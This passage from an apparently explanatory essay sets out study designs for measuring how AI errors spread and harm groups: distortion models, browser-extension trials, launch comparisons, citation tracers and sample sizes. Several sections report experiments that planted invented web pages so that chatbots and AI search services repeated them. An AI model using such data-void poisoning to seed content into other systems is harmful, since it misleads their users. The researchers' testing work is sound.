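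The paper is more useful on where to filter. When most people listen to a few central sources, distortion that starts there has the most influence in the long run, so limited filtering effort achieves more there than if it is spread evenly. For a small language, Wikipedia may be such a source for AI systems even if hardly any speakers read it. By this reasoning, deleting bad Greenlandic articles was a sensible use of one administrator's time, as long as developers use the cleaned copy.

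### What the equations leave out

The full model leaves out new AI errors. The AI's distortion comes only from its own earlier distortion and from people's, so if both start at zero, they stay at zero. Real AI models keep making new mistakes, partly because they have to guess at facts that rarely appear in their training data.

If each round of retraining also adds a small constant error, distortion no longer dies out when m + b is below 1 but settles at a fixed level, which can be high. In the stable case with a = 1.3, the AI's distortion would end up 8.5 times as high as if developers had retrained it on accurate social content. A society could therefore be well inside the model's stable region and still have a serious problem.

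The equations are also an approximation for beliefs close to the truth, so they can show that a small distortion would start to grow, but not how far. People might check more once errors became obvious, which would raise d. The model tracks only the size of distortion, so two opposite errors can't cancel, and it treats AI as a single system. Simulations with many separate users and chatbots could relax some of these assumptions.

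Bos and Bosi don't estimate any of the quantities from data. Surveys could give a rough idea of the AI share, but amplification and checking are much harder to measure, and the result is sensitive to both. With a checking rate of 20% and an AI share of 30%, the threshold is an amplification of about 1.36, and nobody knows whether any real society is above or below it.

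## Studies that could test the whole path from error to harm

To measure the quantities in Bos and Bosi's equations, researchers would have to follow errors through several steps, but each existing study covers only one or two. None shows how much worse off a group of people is because of AI errors.

### The quantity to estimate

Take a group and an outcome that concerns it as a whole, such as the share of its members who believe a falsehood or the money a council wastes in a year. Then imagine the same group over the same period with the same AI systems, minus their errors:

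effect of AI errors = outcome with the errors − outcome without them

Before they start, researchers have to decide what "without the errors" means. If every wrong answer became a right one, the comparison would measure the harm of being told something false instead of something true. If wrong answers became "I don't know", people would look elsewhere, and some would find the same falsehood there. If the AI product disappeared altogether, people would lose its right answers too, so the comparison would measure the effect of the whole product rather than of its errors.

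The effect includes people who never used the AI but heard the error from a neighbour.

### Why multiplying average rates misleads

A tempting shortcut is to take the published rate for each step and multiply them. Suppose people ask 10,000 questions, half of them easy and half hard, and that anyone who checks a wrong answer catches it:

| | Easy questions | Hard questions | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
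| Answers that are wrong | 2% | 18% | 10% |
| Answers that people don't check | 20% | 80% | 50% |
| Unchecked errors that do harm | 1% | 5% | 3% |

Multiplying the averages gives 10,000 × 0.10 × 0.50 × 0.03 = 15 harmful errors. The actual number is 36, nearly all from hard questions (5,000 × 0.18 × 0.80 × 0.05). Multiplying the averages understates the harm because the questions with more errors are also checked less. This is likely in practice, since a data void makes it harder for the model to answer correctly and for the reader to check the answer. If errors were concentrated on trivial questions instead, multiplying the averages would overstate the harm.

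Multiplying the rates works if each one describes only the cases that got through the previous step. Here 10% of answers are wrong, people fail to check 74% of those, and 4.9% of the unchecked errors do harm, which again gives 36 harms per 10,000 answers. But the published rates come from different questions and people. Oumi measured errors on a hard benchmark, Pew recorded clicks on everyday searches, and the Wharton experiments used trick puzzles. A single study would have to follow the same answers through every step. Even then, some of the 36 harms might have happened without AI.

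### What each design can test

| Design | Steps it can test | What it assumes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Invented terms on randomly chosen types of website | Generation and exposure | AI systems treat the terms like real obscure topics |
| Browser tools that hide or change AI answers | Exposure and acceptance | Participants don't notice the change or get the original answers elsewhere |
| Comparing countries before and after a launch | The total effect, without the separate steps | The countries would otherwise have followed parallel trends |
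| Invented references as tracers | Spread and lasting record | Researchers can tell copies from independent inventions |
| Randomising whole communities | Acceptance, spread and harm | The communities have little contact with one another |
| Reconstructing decisions from documents | Acceptance, spread and harm within an institution | The records show who knew what, and when |

### Invented terms in many places

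Researchers could invent a hundred harmless terms instead of a single one such as bixonimania. After checking that no AI system already describes them, they could randomly assign each term to appear in a blog post, in a preprint or nowhere.

*Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs* (Guerra, Jobe and colleagues, 2026) came close to this. The researchers made up 56 topics, such as "algorithmic sanctuary zones" in offices, and published one page about each. They put 20 pages on an established website, 21 on new sites that they submitted to Google and 15 on new sites that they left for search engines to find. After 25 days they asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro about each topic in three tones. Of the 504 answers, 31% used the invented content or linked to it. None of those answers were about the topics of the 15 pages left for search engines to find.

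Gemini picked up the content in 78% of answers when it was on the established site and 14% when it was on a new site submitted to Google. ChatGPT picked it up in 38% and 43% of answers, respectively. A study of only one chatbot could therefore have concluded either that the type of site matters a lot or that it matters little.

Guerra and colleagues don't say they assigned topics to sites at random, so the topics on the established site may have been easier for the systems to accept. Also, the 504 answers are worth only roughly 130 independent ones for comparing sites (504 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.37)), because each topic has nine answers and about 37% of the variation that the measured factors left unexplained was between topics. Adding topics would help much more than asking more questions about the same 56.

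Results for invented terms may also exaggerate the influence of a single page, because no other pages compete with it. Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, published posts on several platforms and questioned ten AI search services daily. Once a service had started citing the posts, 63% of its later answers about an invented concept cited them, compared with 19% for an already widely discussed opinion topic. Planted details appeared in 32% and 3.5% of the answers, respectively. The questions also differed between the two topics, so competition from other pages may not explain the whole gap. In a further test, nine of ten invented everyday topics appeared in at least one service's answers.

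Researchers can find out which page a system used by putting the pages on their own servers. On other people's sites, they can see only the system's answer. *Fetch, Read, Reuse* (2026) combines codes planted in the pages with logs of every request to the server. Even with these logs, a missing request wouldn't prove that the model had learned the term in training, since the AI system could have used a search engine's stored copy.

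Researchers can also audit chatbots for falsehoods already in circulation instead of planting new ones, but this gives weaker evidence about causes. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (2025) found that 5% of answers from four chatbots repeated Kremlin disinformation, and attributed this mainly to data voids, which are topics with few good sources. That is plausible, but these topics may differ from others in many other ways too.

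### Browser tools that change what people see

Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, built a Chrome extension that removed AI Overviews from search pages and moved the other results up. For two weeks, 374 American volunteers searched without overviews, while 396 others saw Google's normal pages. When an overview appeared, it reduced clicks to outside websites by 38% and made searches 33% more likely to end without one. Agarwal and Sen later revised these figures to 39.8% and 34.5% in a summary. People without overviews were just as satisfied with their searches.

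The experiment answers a question that Pew's browsing data had left open. In its control group, people made 0.38 outside clicks per search with an overview and 0.63 without one. The randomised comparison was 0.38 against 0.61, so the simple comparison was about right in this case, though it took an experiment to show that.

Agarwal and Sen measured clicks and satisfaction, not beliefs, and their extension hid correct overviews as well as wrong ones. Measuring the effect of errors would require an extension that leaves correct overviews alone and replaces wrong ones with checked answers. Researchers could then ask participants about the same facts a few weeks later.

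Such a study would need many people because each person sees few errors. The 770 participants in the two main groups made about 91 searches each, and 42% of those searches triggered an overview. If a third of these overviews answered factual questions and 9% of those answers were wrong, each person would see about one wrong overview in two weeks, usually on a different subject from the one others saw.

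The design fails if people notice the change and react to it. Over 95% of participants in the two main groups noticed nothing or weren't sure. The extension sent a third group to Google's conversational AI Mode, but many people in that group uninstalled the extension or found ways around it, so that group's results are only exploratory. A desktop extension also can't change what people see on their phones or hear from friends.

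### Countries before and after a launch

Companies often launch a feature in some countries first. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan (2026), in *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic*, used the US launch of AI Overviews in May 2024. They compared search-engine visits to about half a million English Wikipedia articles with those to the German versions and, separately, the French versions. After the launch, visits to the English articles fell by 5.45% relative to the German ones and by 4.82% relative to the French ones.

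The method, called difference-in-differences, subtracts the change in the comparison group from the change in the group that got the feature. It assumes that, without the feature, both groups would have changed by the same percentage. The English, German and French figures moved closely together before May 2024, which supports the assumption but can't prove it.

Language is also a rough substitute for country, because only about 40% of English Wikipedia's traffic comes from the United States. If only American readers had reacted, their visits would have fallen by about 14% (5.45% ÷ 0.40). The true figure is probably lower, since Google extended the feature to other countries over the following months.

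In *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes*, Corpus, Gilbert and colleagues (2025) studied an AI writing tool that the petition site Change.org introduced in the United States, Britain and Canada eleven weeks before Australia. Petitions became about 54 words longer and more similar to one another. The share that received a comment within 30 days changed by −2.5 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −6.4 to 1.3, so there was no sign of improvement. A study of AI errors that measured only the text would not show whether outcomes also changed.

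To separate the effects of a feature's right and wrong answers, which reach people together at launch, researchers could run the test proposed for careless speech in both countries before and after the launch. Its questions would cover facts that the feature gets wrong and facts that it gets right. Suppose half the people in each country know each kind of fact at the start. In the launch country, knowledge of the facts that the feature gets wrong then falls to 46% and knowledge of the others rises to 53%, while in the comparison country both rise to 51%. Relative to the comparison country, the wrong answers would have lowered knowledge by 5 percentage points and the right ones would have raised it by 2.

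This would still fail if an election or a news story changed what people in one country knew. It is also too late to study the first launch of AI Overviews this way, because nobody can now survey people as they were before it. Researchers would have to prepare the questions before the next feature launches.

### Following invented references

Researchers can use an invented reference to trace how an error spreads, because if a later paper cites the same nonexistent work, the reference must have come from somewhere. The details are often distinctive. *Testing Our Foundations* describes one reference whose supposed authors are all prominent in computing education but published nothing together that year.

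To measure how often authors copy invented references, researchers could record when each one first appeared and search later papers for the same details. They would also need to ask several models about the topic many times, to estimate how often a model produces the same reference independently. Suppose 1,000 invented references reappear 150 times within a year, and independent invention accounts for 50 of those. The other 100 are copies, a rate of 0.1 per reference. At that rate, Haber's proposal to concentrate on replication would prevent few errors. Sakai and colleagues found more than 100 affected papers in the main proceedings and companion volume of one 2025 conference, so researchers would have plenty of references to start with.

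Authors can pick up an invented reference without using AI themselves, for instance from a Google Scholar entry for a nonexistent paper. *GhostCite* (2026) warns that models trained on papers with invented references may reproduce them. Researchers could test this by checking whether a model completes invented references that appeared before its training cut-off more accurately than similar ones that appeared afterwards.

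Tracers can't show that anyone believed the reference or made a worse decision because of it, or that an AI system rather than a paper mill invented it.

### Randomising whole communities

If researchers correct AI answers for half the people in a town, the other half may also benefit because they hear fewer errors from their neighbours. Comparing the two halves would then understate the effect of the corrections. Vaccine researchers have the same problem because vaccinated people also protect others, so they sometimes assign whole villages to a vaccine or a placebo.

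For AI errors, researchers could randomly choose towns, then randomly choose residents within those towns to get corrected answers. Suppose 12% of people believe a certain falsehood in towns where no one gets corrected answers. In the chosen towns, the share is 10% among residents who get them and 11% among the other residents. Comparing these two groups would show an effect of 1 percentage point. Comparing residents who get corrected answers with people in the other towns would show the full effect of 2 points. The drop from 12% to 11% is the benefit that spread to residents who didn't get corrected answers.

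No such trial of AI errors seems to exist yet. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan mention a study by Zhang and colleagues in which comments and the number of commenters in Reddit communities rose after exposure to AI Overviews. The study shows that researchers can measure activity across a whole community, but it didn't assign communities at random or measure errors.

Community trials fail when members of different communities talk to one another, which is hard to prevent online. They are also expensive because when the outcome is a town council's decision, a town with a thousand participants provides only one observation.

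### Reconstructing decisions

Some harms depend on a single decision by one institution, which no experiment can repeat. Investigators have to work from emails, drafts, minutes and interviews. They can list the possible reasons for the decision, work out what evidence each would have left in the records, and date every appearance of the false claim. The cause of the Birmingham ban is still disputed, which shows how much a missing date or an unrecorded call can matter.

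To include errors that nobody caught, researchers could randomly sample a few hundred council decisions or court orders, check every factual claim in them, and reconstruct how the ones that rely on a false AI answer were made.

An experiment could then help estimate what the original officials would have decided without the false claim. Panels of experienced officials would receive the same case file, but only half would see the claim. If 60% of the panels that saw it and 55% of those that did not recommended a ban, the claim would have changed the recommendation of about one panel in twenty. This would be only a rough guide, because the panels would not face the pressure that the original officials did.

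### How many people a study needs

Most users don't see a wrong AI answer on any given subject, so the average effect is small. Suppose 10% of users already hold a false belief, a wrong answer raises that share by 20 percentage points among those who see it, and 9% of users see one. The average effect is 0.09 × 20 = 1.8 points, so a study has to distinguish a 10% rate of false belief from an 11.8% rate.

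The standard formula for the number of people in each arm (the group with the errors and the group without them) is:

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two shares, and 7.85 is the constant for 80% power at the usual 5% significance level. With 80% power, a study detects a real effect of this size four times out of five. The formula gives about 4,700 people per arm.

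Members of the same community resemble one another, so if researchers randomise communities instead of individuals, each additional member adds less information. With 50 people per community and a correlation of 0.02 between their outcomes, the required sample increases by a factor of 1 + 49 × 0.02 = 1.98, to about 9,300 people, or 187 communities, per arm.

| Situation | Shares to compare | People per arm |
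| --- | --- | --- |
| Everyone sees the answer, wrong in one arm | 10% and 30% | 59 |
| 9% of users see a wrong answer | 10% and 11.8% | 4,700 |
| The same, in communities of 50 | 10% and 11.8% | 9,300 |
| 3% of users see a wrong answer | 10% and 10.6% | 40,000 |

This is why laboratory experiments can measure an effect on belief with a few dozen people per group, while a study of ordinary use needs thousands. Using this outcome measure, an experiment as large as Agarwal and Sen's would reliably detect only a rise of about seven points or more. Asking each person about many facts would help, as would choosing facts that AI systems often get wrong.

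### Surveys and simulations

Surveys are cheaper, but most can't show what causes what. In *Where Risk Travels*, Yao and Xi (2026) applied the social amplification framework to a survey of 811 users of generative AI in mainland China. People who perceived more hallucinations tended to perceive more media hype and more risk, and to be more willing to share information. Neither perceived media hype nor perceived government failure was related to more checking.

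*What Drives the Rise in Risk Perception?* (Liu, 2026) surveyed 141 users and found that those who perceived more risk tended to be more willing to check (a correlation of 0.46). The two surveys differ in their questions, samples and statistical models, which may explain why their results appear to conflict.

Both surveys asked people about their perceptions and intentions only once. Worrying about hallucinations may lead people to check answers, but checking answers may also lead them to find more errors and start to worry. A single survey can't distinguish between these explanations. Neither survey recorded how many AI errors people had actually seen, and people don't always check the answers they intend to check. A better study would survey the same people several times and compare their responses with records of what they saw and clicked.

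Simulations can follow an error through a whole population, but only under rules the researchers choose. *Quantifying the uncertainty of LLM hallucination spreading in complex adaptive social networks* (Hao, Wu and colleagues, 2024) simulated 2,000 students who receive false text from versions of GPT-3.5 and may pass it on. Each student has a level of discernment, based on US education statistics, and recognises the text as false if that level is above the text's "truthfulness" score. The score comes from how often another GPT-3.5 model failed to recognise the text as false.

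In most of the simulations, nearly everyone receives the falsehood. But text scoring 0.375 doesn't spread, and text scoring 0.425 spreads slowly. The result therefore depends heavily on a score that nobody has tested on human readers, and on the assumption that education measures the ability to spot falsehoods. The researchers also instructed the model to write hallucinations, so the text may not resemble accidental errors.

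Hao and colleagues based some of their simulation's settings on real data, such as how many contacts people have in an online network. They checked the simulated spread only by comparing the shape of its curve with one from an earlier rumour model. The number of spreaders rises quickly and then falls to zero in both, as it would in many models where people share something once and stop. The simulation could help researchers decide what to measure in a community trial, but it isn't evidence that real hallucinations reach nearly everyone.

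### Consent, correction and clean-up

The safest experiments remove errors instead of adding them. A browser extension could correct wrong AI Overviews for one group, while the control group sees only what Google would have shown them anyway. Researchers would still record people reading answers known to be false, so the study should exclude medical, financial and safety questions. If a dangerous answer does appear, the researchers should correct it for both groups.

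Telling participants that a study concerns wrong AI answers would probably make them more careful. Researchers can ask for consent to record and change search pages without naming the exact purpose, if an ethics board agrees and the researchers explain the study fully afterwards. They should then give participants the correct answers and test some weeks later whether the corrections worked. People in a community trial who never signed up can't consent individually, which is another reason for researchers only to remove errors, not add them.

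Planting invented terms affects people outside the study. Guerra and colleagues decided against planting a made-up medical regimen, avoided real living people and took their pages offline at the end. Liu, Hong and colleagues excluded health, finance and politics, deleted their own posts within four weeks of each phase and informed all ten AI search services. But one service, Doubao, was still citing posts four days after they were deleted. The researchers also paid a marketing firm $14 to publish posts about a fabricated research topic. The firm put up 13 posts on accounts the researchers didn't control, so they could only ask for the posts to be deleted.

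A cleaner method is to have the browser extension insert the invented page into participants' search results. This keeps the page off the public web, where someone might collect it for training, but it can't show whether a search engine would have found the page or ranked it highly.

### Data that only companies have

Outside researchers see only the answers to their own questions, not what other users asked and saw. Liu, Hong and colleagues had to write their own test questions because the services' query logs are private. Xu and colleagues found that overviews are much rarer for some kinds of query and suspect that Google applies undisclosed rules. If Google changed such a rule during a study, researchers could mistake the effect for a change in users' behaviour.

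Researchers would need the text and time of each answer, how many people saw it, and when the company changed the system. Records of the company's own experiments would be especially useful. Change.org tested its writing tool on some users for 26 weeks before the tool's full launch, but Corpus and colleagues had to leave out that period because they didn't know which users had access.

The Washington Post has shown that a company can run the right kind of trial. *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble* (2026) analyses an experiment from late 2024 in which 10,922 readers saw an AI answer above the newspaper's search results and 26,639 saw only the results. The AI answers diversified readers' collective attention and increased the information they consumed in common. These outcomes describe the readership as a whole, but they do not measure error. The analysis relies on the newspaper's account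 of how it assigned readers to the two groups, which differed slightly before readers' first search.

In the EU, the Digital Services Act allows approved researchers to request data from very large platforms and search engines to study systemic risks. Without such access, a company could choose which experiments to share. Registering studies in advance makes selective reporting easier to notice. For example, readers can compare the number of people who took part in Agarwal and Sen's experiment, *AI Summaries and Online Search Behavior*, which was 1,065, with the target of about 1,500 in its registry entry.

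### One combined study

A study of the whole path could recruit 374 clubs, student societies and residents' associations with about 50 members each. Every group would get a small budget to plan ten outings over a year. Beforehand, the researchers would collect several hundred facts that AI Overviews often get wrong, such as the opening days, ticket prices and wheelchair access of possible destinations.

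All members would install a browser extension. In half the groups, chosen at random, the extension would replace wrong overviews on these facts with correct ones. The other groups would see Google's usual answers. Ideally, Google would make the same changes on members' phones.

| Step | Measure |
| --- | --- |
| Generation and exposure | Wrong overviews that Google produces for members' searches, and those that reach their screens |
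| Acceptance | Members' answers to questions about the same facts a month later |
| Spread | Wrong beliefs among members who never searched for the fact |
| Lasting record | Errors in the group's minutes and its private guide to destinations |
| Harm | Outings that go wrong because of a false belief, with the money and hours lost |

Researchers could trace the effect of a wrong opening day that appears only in an overview by checking the minutes, which would record the facts each decision relied on. Assessors who don't know what a group saw would judge whether its outing had gone wrong. Afterwards, the researchers would correct the guides and refund any losses.

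The main outcome would be the share of outings that go wrong. If this is 20% in the groups with corrected answers, a study with one outing per group could reliably detect only a rise to about 33%. Ten outings per group, with a correlation of 0.05 between outings by the same group, would let it detect a rise to about 25%. A difference of 5 percentage points is therefore a reasonable threshold to set in advance. Even a clear result might not apply to courts or hospitals, which might check more carefully or have more to lose than groups planning outings.

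If both sets of groups saw about the same number of wrong overviews, the experiment would have failed to change exposure and couldn't test the claim. If the groups with Google's usual answers saw many more wrong overviews and their members held more false beliefs, but their outings went wrong no more often, the errors would have misled people without harming the group. If outings in both sets went wrong equally often, the 95% interval for the difference would extend about 3 points either side of zero. That would rule out a 5-point increase and count against the claim that AI errors cause collective harm in this setting.
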